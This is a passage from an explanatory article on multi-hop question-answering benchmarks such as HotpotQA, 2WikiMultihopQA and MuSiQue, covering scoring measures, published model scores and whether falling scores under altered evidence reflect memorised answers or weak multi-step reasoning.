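# What Falling Scores on Multi-Hop Question Answering Show When the Supporting Evidence Is Altered

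## The benchmarks, the scores and the ways evidence is altered

In multi-hop question answering, a language model must combine facts from several passages to answer a single question. For example, answering "Who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*?" requires one passage that names Orion Pictures as the distributor and another that names Mike Medavoy as a founder of Orion. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) defines the number of hops as the number of contexts a reader needs, however many inferences the reader then makes, so a two-hop question can still require comparing two dates or counting the members of two bands.

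Researchers test multi-hop question answering with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. The three standard ones are HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. All three draw on English Wikipedia and supply a set of passages with every question. Supporting passages, which many papers call gold passages, contain the needed facts, and the rest are distractors. When evaluators rewrite the passages, models usually score lower. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the drop, and much of the disagreement is about how the questions were built and which words the evaluators changed.

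### Three benchmarks from Wikipedia

HotpotQA is the oldest of these benchmarks. To build it, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) started from the hyperlinks in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. A link usually means that the subjects of the two articles are related, so they showed crowd workers a paragraph from each and asked for a question that needed both. For example, to find out when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a reader must first work out that he is Thom Yorke. Yorke is the bridge entity, and questions of this form are called bridge questions. For the other main type, comparison questions, workers saw two entities from the same list and asked something about the pair, such as which of two basketball players had played for more teams. About 80% of the questions are bridge questions and 20% are comparison questions, according to *Single Sequence Prediction over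 Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023).

In HotpotQA's distractor setting, a model receives the two supporting paragraphs shuffled with eight others, which a search program picked for their word overlap with the question. In a harder setting, the model must find the supporting paragraphs among the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Yang and colleagues checked 100 of the handwritten questions from the development and test sets and found that about six needed only one paragraph and two had no answer in the text.

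Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, replaced the crowd workers with templates. Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. Two triples that share an entity form a chain. For example, Summit Entertainment distributed *La La Land*, and Bernd Eichinger founded Summit Entertainment. A template turns the chain into a question of the same form as the *UHF* one. Their program kept a chain only if the first article mentioned the bridge entity and did not contain the answer.

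The result, 2WikiMultihopQA, has four question types. Compositional questions are chains like the one above. Inference questions are chains whose two relations combine into a third that has its own name, as when a father's father is a grandfather. The other two types are plain comparison and bridge-comparison. A bridge-comparison question, such as which of two films has the older director, needs four supporting passages, while the other types need two. Automatic generation introduced some errors, and when Ho and colleagues examined 100 training examples, they found eight in which the Wikipedia text did not support the Wikidata fact.

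Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built MuSiQue because they were dissatisfied with both earlier benchmarks. *MuSiQue* gives the example of a HotpotQA question about the satirical novel for which the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known. A model is meant to identify Kurt Vonnegut first, but it can skip that step and still be right, because only one person in the supplied paragraphs is best known for a satirical novel. The paper explains the incentive to take such shortcuts with a simple calculation. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Working through all *k* steps then succeeds with probability at most *p*^*k*, which is about 0.66 for *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 4. If the model can guess the last step without the earlier ones with probability *r*, the shortcut is more likely to succeed whenever *r* is larger than *p*^*k*,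 and *r* does not shrink as the number of steps grows.

To keep *r* low, MuSiQue built its questions from single-hop questions in five existing datasets, joining pairs in which the answer to the first appears in the second. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" MuSiQue then tested trained models on the first question without a passage and on the second with the linking name masked, and dropped the pair if the models did too well on either. The no-passage filter kept 74.5% of the first questions, while the masking filter kept only 26.5% of the second. The filtering models were versions of Longformer-Large, a 2020 system that is tiny by present standards, so the no-passage filter removed questions that a 2020 model could answer from memory, far fewer than a 2026 model could answer.

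Trivedi and colleagues then chained the surviving pairs into questions of two to four hops, in six shapes, some of them branching, and crowd workers phrased the questions naturally. The distractors are also harder, because they come from passages that support other MuSiQue questions and are selected by a search that leaves out the intermediate answers. A second version of the dataset pairs each question with an unanswerable counterpart, whose passages lack the answer to one of the hops.

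| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 112,779 | 192,606 | 24,814 |
| Hops | 2 | 2 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Passages supplied | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Supporting passages, average | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Words of text, median | 897 | 470 | 1,671 |

The averages for supporting passages come from samples of 500 questions per benchmark in *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026). The word counts come from *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), whose 2WikiMultihopQA sample consists mostly of four-passage questions. This is little text for a current model, so any difficulty lies in picking out and combining the right facts.

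### Exact match and F1

The two usual measures compare the model's answer with the reference answer word by word. Before comparing, the scoring program normalises both: Liu (2026), in *Track, Rank, Crack*, lists lowercasing, dropping articles and tidying whitespace. Exact match (EM) is then the share of answers identical to the reference. For *N* questions with answers *a* and references *g*,

$$\mathrm{EM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,a_i = g_i\,]$$

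where the bracket counts 1 if the two strings agree and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit. For one question, precision *P* is the share of words in the answer that also occur in the reference, recall *R* is the share of words in the reference that also occur in the answer, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The reported score is the average over questions.

If the reference answer is "Mike Medavoy" and the model answers "Medavoy", EM is 0 because the strings differ. The model's one word is in the reference, so precision is 1. It covers one of the reference's two words, so recall is 1/2, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. The full sentence "The founder was Mike Medavoy" also gets an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.67, but with a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1. The wrong answer "Mike Nichols" still gets an F1 of 0.5 because the first name matches.

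EM is stricter than a human marker, so benchmarks soften it by listing aliases, which are other acceptable forms of the answer. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) scores MuSiQue this way. Aliases do not cover every correct answer. Medavoy founded Orion with several colleagues, so a model that answers "Arthur Krim" is correct but scores 0 unless the key includes him. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reviewed a sample of 80 MuSiQue questions in *REALHOP* and discarded seven for defects of this sort. One of the seven asks which county borders Bancroft's county, but several do and the key lists only one.

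Many recent papers therefore use looser measures. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference, and separately uses a second language model to judge whether the two mean the same thing. The choice of measure affects the scores. In Liu's tests, 4.4% of answers to four-hop MuSiQue questions contained the reference but failed EM because of extra words around it.

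### Scores on the unaltered benchmarks

Current models get most of these questions right when given the original passages. Tao and colleagues gave three 2026 models the full set of passages and used a judge model to mark the answers. All three scored between 80% and 90% on each benchmark.

Papers that use EM report lower scores. Liu ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent that had to search each question's own 10 or 20 passages instead of seeing them all at once. One version used ReAct, a common method that alternates reasoning with searching. Another, Liu's own system SLEUTH, also made the model keep structured notes of facts, hypotheses and open questions. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) tested ten somewhat older models, the strongest of which was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

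| Model and setting | Measure | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, all passages (Tao and colleagues) | Judge | 80.7 | 89.7 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, all passages (Tao and colleagues) | Judge | 80.7 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max, all passages (Tao and colleagues) | Judge | 82.3 | 88.7 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SLEUTH agent (Liu) | EM | 66.1 | 76.4 | 66.5 / 63.7 / 53.1 by hops |
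| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ReAct agent (Liu) | EM | 60.2 | 73.1 | 54.6 / 52.0 / 42.0 by hops |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Yun and colleagues) | EM (F1) | 66.3 (81.5) | 73.5 (82.9) | 59.1 (74.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Yun and colleagues) | EM (F1) | 64.2 (80.4) | 68.6 (77.9) | 54.9 (70.7) |

The three MuSiQue figures in Liu's rows are for two, three and four hops.

The rows of the table differ in scoring and in how the model obtained the text, so the table should not be read from bottom to top as a record of progress. The MuSiQue figures from Yun and colleagues are also identical to those they report for a setting with only the supporting passages. The ReAct and SLEUTH rows use the same model, but their MuSiQue scores differ by 11 to 12 points.

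The natural ceiling on these benchmarks is also below 100. Trivedi and colleagues had the same group of crowd workers answer 125 questions from each benchmark, and the workers' most common answers scored an F1 of 84.5 on HotpotQA, 83.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 78.0 on MuSiQue. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores within about four points of the workers on all three, though the workers were given distractors on MuSiQue. The best model that Trivedi and colleagues trained at the time scored 49.8 on MuSiQue.

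### Six alterations of one question

The *UHF* question illustrates how evaluators alter the evidence. In this example, passage A reads "Orion Pictures distributed *UHF*", passage B reads "Mike Medavoy founded Orion Pictures", and eight other passages are distractors. The invented names below are illustrative.

| Alteration | What changes | What stays the same | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
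| Counterfactual edit | B becomes "Daniel Harlow founded Orion Pictures" | The question, passage A, the names *UHF* and Orion | Daniel Harlow, if the passages are the authority |
| Full renaming | The question asks about the film *Larkspur Nine*; A and B now concern Corvane Pictures and its founder Owen Strand | The two hops, the relations, the sentence structure | Owen Strand |
| Rewording | A becomes "*UHF* reached cinemas through its distributor, Orion Pictures" | Every name and fact, and the question | Mike Medavoy |
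| Moving passages | A and B go from first and second place to ninth and fourth | Every word of every passage | Mike Medavoy |
| False chain of evidence | Two new passages: "Calder Records released the soundtrack of *UHF*" and "Ruth Pell founded Calder Records" | All the original text, and the question | Mike Medavoy |
| Deleting a passage | B disappears | The question and the other nine passages | None that the passages support |

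Four terms help distinguish what these alterations act on. Parametric knowledge is the facts that a model stored in its weights during training. A model trained on enough film history can name Medavoy without any passages, and Yun and colleagues report one that did. Contamination means, more narrowly, that the benchmark's own questions and answers were in the training data. A model's weights can store who founded Orion even if the *UHF* question was not in its training data.

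A knowledge conflict arises when a passage disagrees with what the model has stored. The counterfactual edit creates one on purpose, since naming Daniel Harlow as the founder of Orion may well contradict what the model has stored. Full renaming also stops the model from using the memorised answer, but it creates no conflict because the model has stored nothing about Corvane Pictures. Distribution shift, the last of the four, is a difference in style, names, order or format between the test text and the text a model was trained on. Any of the alterations can cause some distribution shift. Renaming produces combinations of names that are absent from any model's training text, and using a language model to rewrite the passages also changes their style.

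Published tests seldom match a single row of the table exactly. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) come close to the counterfactual edit. They change one assertion in a passage so that it supports a false answer of the same type, and leave the rest of the passage alone. Yun and colleagues combine a counterfactual edit with a rewording. They keep the question but replace the answer at every hop with a fictional entity, so in the *UHF* case both the distributor and its founder would be new. A language model then rewrites the supporting passages to fit the new facts, adjusting syntax and flow.

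The two groups also score the fictional answer in opposite ways. Yun and colleagues tell the model to rely only on the passages and count the fictional answer, such as "Daniel Harlow", as correct. Zhou and colleagues keep the real answer as the reference and count how often the model switches from it to the false one.

Renaming can also be more or less thorough. Tao and colleagues rename the entities in the question, the answer and the chain of facts between them, but insert the new facts into the original passages, which keep their old names as background. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) describes a more thorough method, which generates new passages from a graph of the reasoning steps and checks that the graph's structure is preserved.

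A false chain must be written carefully, because it can easily become a true one. If the extra passage had said that Calder released *UHF* on video, Ruth Pell would be a defensible answer, and a model that gave her name would lose a point unfairly. Tao and colleagues instead change the relation slightly. In their example, the question concerns a manuscript by a man's son, and the added passages lead from a manuscript by his nephew to a different museum. They check the chains and discard any that are ambiguous. Yun and colleagues add one false chain for each hop, each leaving the correct path at a different point, so a four-hop question has more misleading text than a two-hop one.

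Moving text can mean reordering the passages or changing where the answer appears within one of them. Zhou and colleagues keep the order of the documents fixed and put the answer near the beginning, middle or end of its passage.

Unlike the other alterations, deletion leaves a question that the passages cannot answer. In the unanswerable half of MuSiQue, the correct response is to recognise that the question cannot be answered. Tao and colleagues instead keep the original reference answer and measure how often the model still gives it, to test whether the deleted passage mattered. In that design, a large fall in accuracy is the desired result.

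Researchers have three explanations for why scores fall when the evidence is altered. The model may have answered many of the original questions from parametric knowledge, using memorised answers that it could no longer use after the alteration. It may instead be weak at linking facts across several steps, which the alteration exposed by removing shortcuts or adding wrong paths. Or the alteration may have changed the test itself, through unfamiliar text, ambiguous questions or faulty reference answers, so that scores would fall even if the model relied on no memorised answers and reasoned as well as before.

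## The view that the fall exposes memorised answers

The most direct evidence that models already know the answers comes from testing them without the passages. A model's no-context accuracy, which some papers call its closed-book score, is the share of questions it answers correctly when given only the question. If the questions tested only what a model can find in the supplied text, this share would be close to zero, apart from lucky guesses. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, the strongest models tested get roughly a third to two thirds right.

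### Answers without passages

*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without context. GPT-5 did best, correctly answering 37 of 74 HotpotQA questions (50%) and 44 of 70 2WikiMultihopQA questions (63%). These samples are small, so the margin of error is about 11 points either way, but larger tests also found that models could answer questions without context. Kim, Park and Han (2026), in *Hi-Q*, tested GPT-4o-mini this way on 1,000 questions per benchmark as a check on their own search system. Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu (2026), in *GRASP*, did the same with Gemini 3 Flash.

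| Model, no passages | Measure | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Accuracy | 50.0 | 62.9 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Accuracy | 45.9 | 38.6 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Accuracy | 31.1 | 40.0 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Jenkins and colleagues) | EM (F1) | 39.5 (53.2) | 39.6 (49.0) | 17.8 (29.1) |
| GPT-4o-mini (Kim and colleagues) | EM (F1) | 29.4 (39.7) | 23.1 (28.8) | 13.1 (21.7) |
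| GPT-5 (Kim and colleagues) | EM (F1) | – | – | 25.0 (37.6) |

The first three rows are from the small samples. The second benchmark appears in their source as both 2WikiMultihopQA and WikiHop, but WikiHop is the name of an older dataset.

MuSiQue has the lowest scores. Trivedi and colleagues filtered out questions whose first step a 2020 model could answer without a passage, and MuSiQue's longer chains also have more steps at which recall can fail. Even on MuSiQue, GPT-5 gets a quarter of the answers exactly right.

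Some of these correct answers are guesses. A question that asks which of two films has the older director offers two options, so a model that knows neither director is right half the time. Kim and colleagues count 235 comparison questions among their 1,000 from 2WikiMultihopQA. If all of them offer two options, guessing on them would produce a score of about 12 points, which is half of GPT-4o-mini's score on that benchmark. Guessing explains much less of GPT-5's 62.9%, and even less on HotpotQA, where four in five questions are bridge questions, which offer no options.

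A short calculation shows how large a fall memorised answers could cause. Suppose a model knows the answer with probability *k*, and would find it in the passages with probability *r* whether or not it knows it. If either route is enough, its accuracy with the passages is

$$k + (1-k)\,r$$

Once an evaluator changes the facts, the stored answer is useless and accuracy falls by *k*(1 − *r*), to *r*. GPT-5 scored 83.8% on the same HotpotQA questions when it had the supporting passages. With *k* = 0.5, *r* is about 0.68, so GPT-5's score would fall by about 16 points even if it read and reasoned as well as before. The same calculation gives falls of about 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 93.2% with the passages, and between 8 and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 81.1%.

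*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks* also argues that if a model has memorised the answers, the quality of the search that supplies its passages should hardly matter. It cites four search systems that all scored between 83.8% and 86.5% on HotpotQA with GPT-5 answering. But the same four ranged from 71.4% to 90.0% on the second benchmark, where GPT-5 had memorised more of the answers, so the HotpotQA scores may be close only because all four found the right passages.

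Researchers who build search systems already account for memorised answers. Kim and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini as their main model partly because a stronger one answers more questions from memory, which makes its accuracy a poorer measure of the search. Jenkins and colleagues ask a model each question ten times without passages and record the share of correct answers, *r*. When they compare the cost of different systems, they give each correct answer a credit of −log₂ *r*. The credit is 0 for a question the model always answers correctly from memory, 1 for one it gets right half the time, and 3.3 for one it gets right once in ten tries.

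### Knowing the fact and having seen the question

A high no-context score doesn't necessarily indicate contamination, since a model can know the facts without having seen the questions. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks* distinguishes "knowledge leakage", where a model can answer from its parametric knowledge, however it acquired it, from "benchmark aging", where developers reuse a benchmark in training until its contents are in the model's weights. The paper measures only knowledge leakage. GPT-5's no-context score on MuSiQue is nearly double GPT-4o-mini's. Benchmark aging would produce such an increase, but so would a stronger model's retaining more of Wikipedia.

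Writing new questions about the same Wikipedia articles removes the effect of contamination, but a model can still use its knowledge of the facts. Changing the facts in the passages removes both advantages, so an evaluator cannot tell from a fall in the score which of the two had raised the original score. To isolate contamination, an evaluator would have to compare scores on a benchmark's published questions with scores on new, equally difficult questions about the same unaltered facts.

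### CofCA's rewritten passages

*CofCA* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, was an early attempt to measure how much models depend on memorised knowledge. Newer models have since replaced all the ones it tested, but its design is still instructive.

The altered passages began as 300 randomly chosen Wikipedia passages. A language model replaced the names, noun phrases and some other words, and then translation into Chinese and back changed the sentence structure. For example, a passage about Radio City, India's first private FM station, launched on 3 July 2001, became one about Permission, Africa's second public FM station, launched on 4 August 2002. Human reviewers checked the grammar and searched the internet to make sure the new facts did not appear there. This is close to full renaming combined with rewording, though a few real names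 remain.

GPT-4 then wrote three new questions for each rewritten passage, one with two hops, one with three and one with four, along with the sub-questions that lead to each answer. This produced 900 questions and 2,700 sub-questions. For comparison, Wu and colleagues drew 300 questions from each of the three standard benchmarks and told the models to answer from the supplied text.

| EM | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | CofCA, 2 hops | CofCA, 3 hops | CofCA, 4 hops |
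|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 72.2 | 68.7 | 63.9 | 59.4 | 52.3 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4 | 69.9 | 59.7 | 57.3 | 53.1 | 44.5 | 42.3 |
| Bing Chat | 68.1 | 58.9 | 49.6 | 41.9 | 39.6 | 30.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.6 | 56.3 | 49.3 | 40.6 | 37.7 | 32.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 58.2 | 48.5 | 41.3 | 35.0 | 29.6 | 26.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 50.3 | 42.3 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 24.8 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 36.2 | 31.7 | 28.2 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
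| Llama 2 7B | 34.5 | 30.6 | 31.7 | 26.1 | 22.6 | 24.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.6 | 27.4 | 25.2 | 24.7 | 20.8 | 18.6 |

Every model scored lower on CofCA's two-hop questions than on HotpotQA. GPT-4's score fell 16.8 points, from 69.9 to 53.1. Wu and colleagues conclude that scores on the Wikipedia benchmarks are inflated, possibly because contamination lets models rely on memory instead of reasoning.

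Strict scoring is not the main cause of the gap. It does lower some scores. For example, GPT-4 scored 0 for answering "4 August 2002" to a question about Permission's launch because the reference answer was "2002". But when Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference, GPT-4 scored 74.8 on HotpotQA and 57.6 on the two-hop questions, a slightly larger gap than under strict scoring.

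The prompts are harder to rule out as an influence on the gap. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues compared prompts that spelled out the sub-questions with prompts that did not. GPT-4 scored 53.2, 44.5 and 42.1 on the three CofCA sets with the sub-questions, and 43.8, 41.4 and 38.1 without them. Its scores in the table above almost exactly match those with the sub-questions. The F1 scores do not match in the same way, so this is not conclusive, but the main comparison may have given models a hint on CofCA that they did not have on HotpotQA. If so, the gap would be even larger without the hint.

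### Right answers with wrong steps

Wu and colleagues also asked the models the two sub-questions of each two-hop CofCA question separately. Each case falls into one of eight categories, depending on which of the three answers (two to the sub-questions and one to the full question) are right. The approach follows Tang and colleagues, who found in 2021 that pre-LLM systems could answer HotpotQA questions correctly while getting the sub-questions wrong.

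| First step | Second step | Final answer | o1-preview, % | GPT-4, % | GPT-3.5, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 45.2 | 36.3 | 13.3 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 9.8 | 12.3 | 9.3 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 3.2 | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 15.4 | 25.3 | 24.3 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 4.9 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0.8 | 0.3 | 7.3 |
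| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16.6 | 14.3 | 31.7 |

GPT-4 got both steps and the final answer right in 36.3% of cases. Wu and colleagues cite this low figure as a second sign of inflated performance, but in most of the remaining cases GPT-4 got the final answer wrong. Its final answer was correct in 44.3% of cases, well short of the 53.1 in the main results and close to its score without the sub-questions in the prompt. GPT-4 got both steps right for about four in five of its correct final answers, compared with only 43% for GPT-3.5.

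These figures come from the rewritten passages, so they provide little evidence about memorisation. When GPT-3.5 reaches the right answer about an invented radio station despite failing a step, it cannot have recalled the answer from training. It may have guessed from the text, taken a shortcut, or phrased a correct sub-answer in a form that exact match rejects. Wu and colleagues give this breakdown only for CofCA. To connect the steps to memorisation, they would also have needed to show that more of the correct answers on the original benchmarks came despite failed steps.

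### Different questions on the two sides

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, raise a more basic objection to the main comparison, which is that CofCA used one set of passages and questions for the real facts and an entirely different set for the invented ones. They argue that this difference alone could account for the whole gap in scores. Their own benchmark pairs each question with a version of it with the names changed.

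Their objection is easiest to see by adding a score that Wu and colleagues did not measure. Let *A* be a model's score on the benchmark questions and *C* its score on the questions about the rewritten passages. Let *B* be its score on matching questions about the same 300 passages before anyone rewrote them. Then

$$A - C = (A - B) + (B - C)$$

Only *B* − *C* reflects the change from real facts to invented ones, while *A* − *B* reflects the change of questions. Without *B*, we cannot tell how much each change contributed to GPT-4's 16.8-point fall.

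There are several reasons to expect *A* and *B* to differ. Crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's questions, while GPT-4 wrote CofCA's. CofCA draws all the steps of a question from a single passage, which may make it easier than a benchmark that spreads them over several. Its questions also contain some errors. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 check a sample, it judged that the passage did not support the answer key for 6% of two-hop questions, 7% of three-hop questions and 8% of four-hop questions.

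Scores vary with the choice of questions even among standard benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 12.6 points lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA, though both use questions about real facts. Memory may explain some of that difference, since models know fewer of MuSiQue's answers. Still, GPT-4's score on CofCA's two-hop set is 16.8 points below its HotpotQA score but only 4.2 below its MuSiQue score. MuSiQue includes longer questions, so neither comparison is clean, but a fall that depends this heavily on the baseline is weak evidence of memorisation.

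### The test on HotpotQA's own passages

Wu and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that partly answers the objection. They tested six models on three versions of another 300 HotpotQA passages: the originals, the passages with names and other words replaced, and the passages with those words replaced and the text also paraphrased. They used only two-hop questions, to match HotpotQA.

| EM | Original | After word replacement | After paraphrase | Total fall |
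|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78.35 | 71.55 | 68.18 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 | 71.35 | 65.62 | 63.49 | 7.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.58 | 60.74 | 57.94 | 6.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 63.28 | 57.94 | 55.46 | 7.8 |
| Bing Chat | 61.72 | 53.78 | 51.97 | 9.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 56.67 | 52.43 | 49.65 | 7.0 |

All six models lost accuracy at both stages, but much less than in the main comparison. The average fall was 8 points instead of 19. GPT-4's was 7.9 instead of 16.8, Gemini Pro's was 7.8 instead of 23.2, and Bing Chat's was 9.8 instead of 26.2. More than half of the original fall therefore disappears when the altered passages come from the same source as the unaltered ones, as would be expected if Tighidet and colleagues' objection is right.

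The altered passages probably came with newly written questions, while the originals kept HotpotQA's own. The paper does not state directly whether all three versions used the same questions, but Wu and colleagues write that they "only annotated 2-hop questions on both sets of passages", and elsewhere in the paper annotating questions means having a language model write them. The question-writing prompt in the appendix also asks for a new question modelled on an example. The experiment would be much stronger if the three versions had used the same questions, with only the names replaced.

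In that case the experiment controls for the source of the passages and the number of hops, but still not for the difficulty of each question. New questions could be harder than HotpotQA's, which would exaggerate the effect of memory, or easier, which would understate it. GPT-4 could therefore have lost more or less than 7.9 points from being unable to use stored facts.

Chance may also have contributed to the fall. Wu and colleagues tested these models on two separate samples of unaltered HotpotQA questions, one for the main comparison and one for this experiment. GPT-3.5 scored 58.6 on the first and 64.6 on the second, while Bing Chat scored 68.1 and then 61.7. Changing the sample without altering any facts moved both scores by about six points, as much as the models lost on average after word replacement. The fall in all six models is some evidence against chance, but they all answered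 the same questions, so a hard batch would have lowered every score.

The second stage gives the clearest evidence that memory is not the whole explanation. Once the names are invented, a paraphrase takes no further stored knowledge away from the model. In the paper's example, the first stage renames the film director Elliott Lester as Marvin Kellaway, and the second keeps that name, the invented film and the dates. Yet the models' scores fell by a further 1.8 to 3.4 points after the paraphrase. GPT-4 lost 2.1 points, about a quarter of its total fall.

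The loss could come from details that disappeared in translation, from the new wording itself, or from changes to the questions. Awkward English is a less likely cause, at least in this example, because the second stage turns the first-stage text "He commenced his helming genesis in 2007" into a normal sentence about the start of a directing career. The first stage replaces ordinary words with strange ones as well as changing names, and that may account for part of the 5.7 points that GPT-4 lost there. Memorised answers probably account for a few points for these models, although the effect could be larger given the uncertainty about the questions.

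### Whether recall produced the answer

Even a perfect no-context test would show only that a model could recall an answer, not whether it did so when given the passages. Suppose a model answers "Mike Medavoy" when given only the *UHF* question, and gives the same answer when the passages are included. The second time, it may have recalled the name again, or it may equally have taken it from passage B, as it would for a founder it had no memory of.

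The earlier estimate that GPT-5 would lose 16 points assumed that knowing an answer and being able to find it in the text are independent. Without that assumption, the scores are consistent with a loss of anywhere from 0 to 50 points. GPT-5 got 37 of the 74 HotpotQA questions right without passages and 62 right with the supporting ones. Changing the facts would not lower its score if it could also have found all 37 known answers in the text, but would lower it by 50 points if it could have found none of them.

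Some evidence suggests that models do not always use what they know when they are given text. Gemini 3 Flash answered 39.6% of Jenkins and colleagues' 2WikiMultihopQA questions correctly with no passages, but only 36.1% with the results of a single search. The search presumably missed many of the passages the model needed. If the model had relied on memory whenever the text was inadequate, it should have scored at least as well as before. Instead, it must have answered at least 35 of the 1,000 questions correctly without text and incorrectly with it. The instructions that came with the passages may have discouraged it from using outside knowledge.

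A model can also answer from memory in spite of the text it retrieves. Jenkins and colleagues reviewed 50 wrong answers that their search system gave on MuSiQue and attributed 23 to poor judgement about evidence that was sufficient. One of the four recurring causes they describe is the model overriding the retrieved text with its own knowledge. They do not say how many of the 23 this explains, and because they reviewed only wrong answers, they cannot show how often the model reached a correct answer in the same way.

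Kim and colleagues tried to test more directly whether the documents supported correct answers, by requiring the system to ground each answer in specific documents. On 634 MuSiQue questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 47.6 EM under this rule and 47.5 without it. If many of its correct answers had lacked support in the documents, the rule should have lowered the score. However, a model can produce an answer from memory and then find a document to cite for it. GPT-4o-mini can also answer few MuSiQue questions from memory, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

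Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5 used memory at an earlier point, when it rewrote sub-questions for the next search and often filled in bridge entities that no search had returned. A model that remembers that Orion distributed *UHF*, but not who founded Orion, fails the question without passages. Given the passages, it can skip the first hop and go straight to the one about Orion's founder. No-context accuracy doesn't capture this help, and it counts as memorised many answers that the model might have read from the text anyway.

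## The view that the fall exposes weak multi-step reasoning

Besides recalling facts from memory, a model can skip a hop by using cues in the supplied text. These cues often reveal the answer even if the model has no prior information about anyone in the question. In the Vonnegut question, for example, only one person in the passages is best known for a satirical novel. On this view, models answer many of the original questions correctly by using such cues, and they fail when an evaluator adds text that fits the cue but leads to a wrong answer.

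### Questions that need only one hop

The first evidence came from models that could not combine paragraphs. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained the language model BERT to read HotpotQA one paragraph at a time. For each of the ten paragraphs, BERT produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The final answer came from the paragraph with the lowest such score. This model reached an F1 of 67.1, when the best system on the public leaderboard scored 69.8. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. The intended first step is to identify the animal as the bonobo, but a model can skip that step because only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, and it gives the former name, pygmy chimpanzee.

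People can take the same shortcut. Graduate students who saw all ten paragraphs scored an F1 of 87.4 on 200 bridge questions, and a different group who did not see one of the two supporting paragraphs scored 82.1. Min and colleagues also sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and judged that only 27 needed both hops. In another 35 the distractors were too weak, mostly because only one passage mentioned the right type of answer. In 26, part of the question was redundant. For example, one question describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures as the father of modern American shipbuilding, which a reader can ignore because the company had only one founder. Eight were ordinary single-hop questions and four had faulty answers.

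Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored each sentence without access to the others. For 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, the sentence it picked contained the answer, compared with 5.4% for a random pick. One example question is "In which city does the Oberoi family's hotel company have its head office?" A sentence describing a hotel company "with its head office in Delhi" shares so many words with the question that the model can find it without identifying the family's company. Chen and Durrett warn that their method may overstate how many questions a single-hop model could answer, since a sentence can contain several plausible answers.

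These findings influenced later benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked 2WikiMultihopQA with a single-hop BERT model, which scored 8.7 F1 points lower than on HotpotQA. Trivedi and colleagues built their filters for MuSiQue to remove questions with shortcuts. But a model may still follow the whole chain when a question has a shortcut, so evaluators needed a way to tell which of the two a model had used.

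### Passages that fit the shortcut

In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) found a shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions and tried to make such shortcuts lead to wrong answers. In one example, a passage reports that the singer Sachin Warrier worked for Tata Consultancy Services, and another that the company is headquartered in Mumbai. Their program copied the second passage, changed Mumbai to Delhi, and replaced the company's name with an unrelated title from elsewhere in the dataset. A model that searches for the word "headquartered" now finds both cities, but following the chain from the singer to his employer still leads only to Mumbai.

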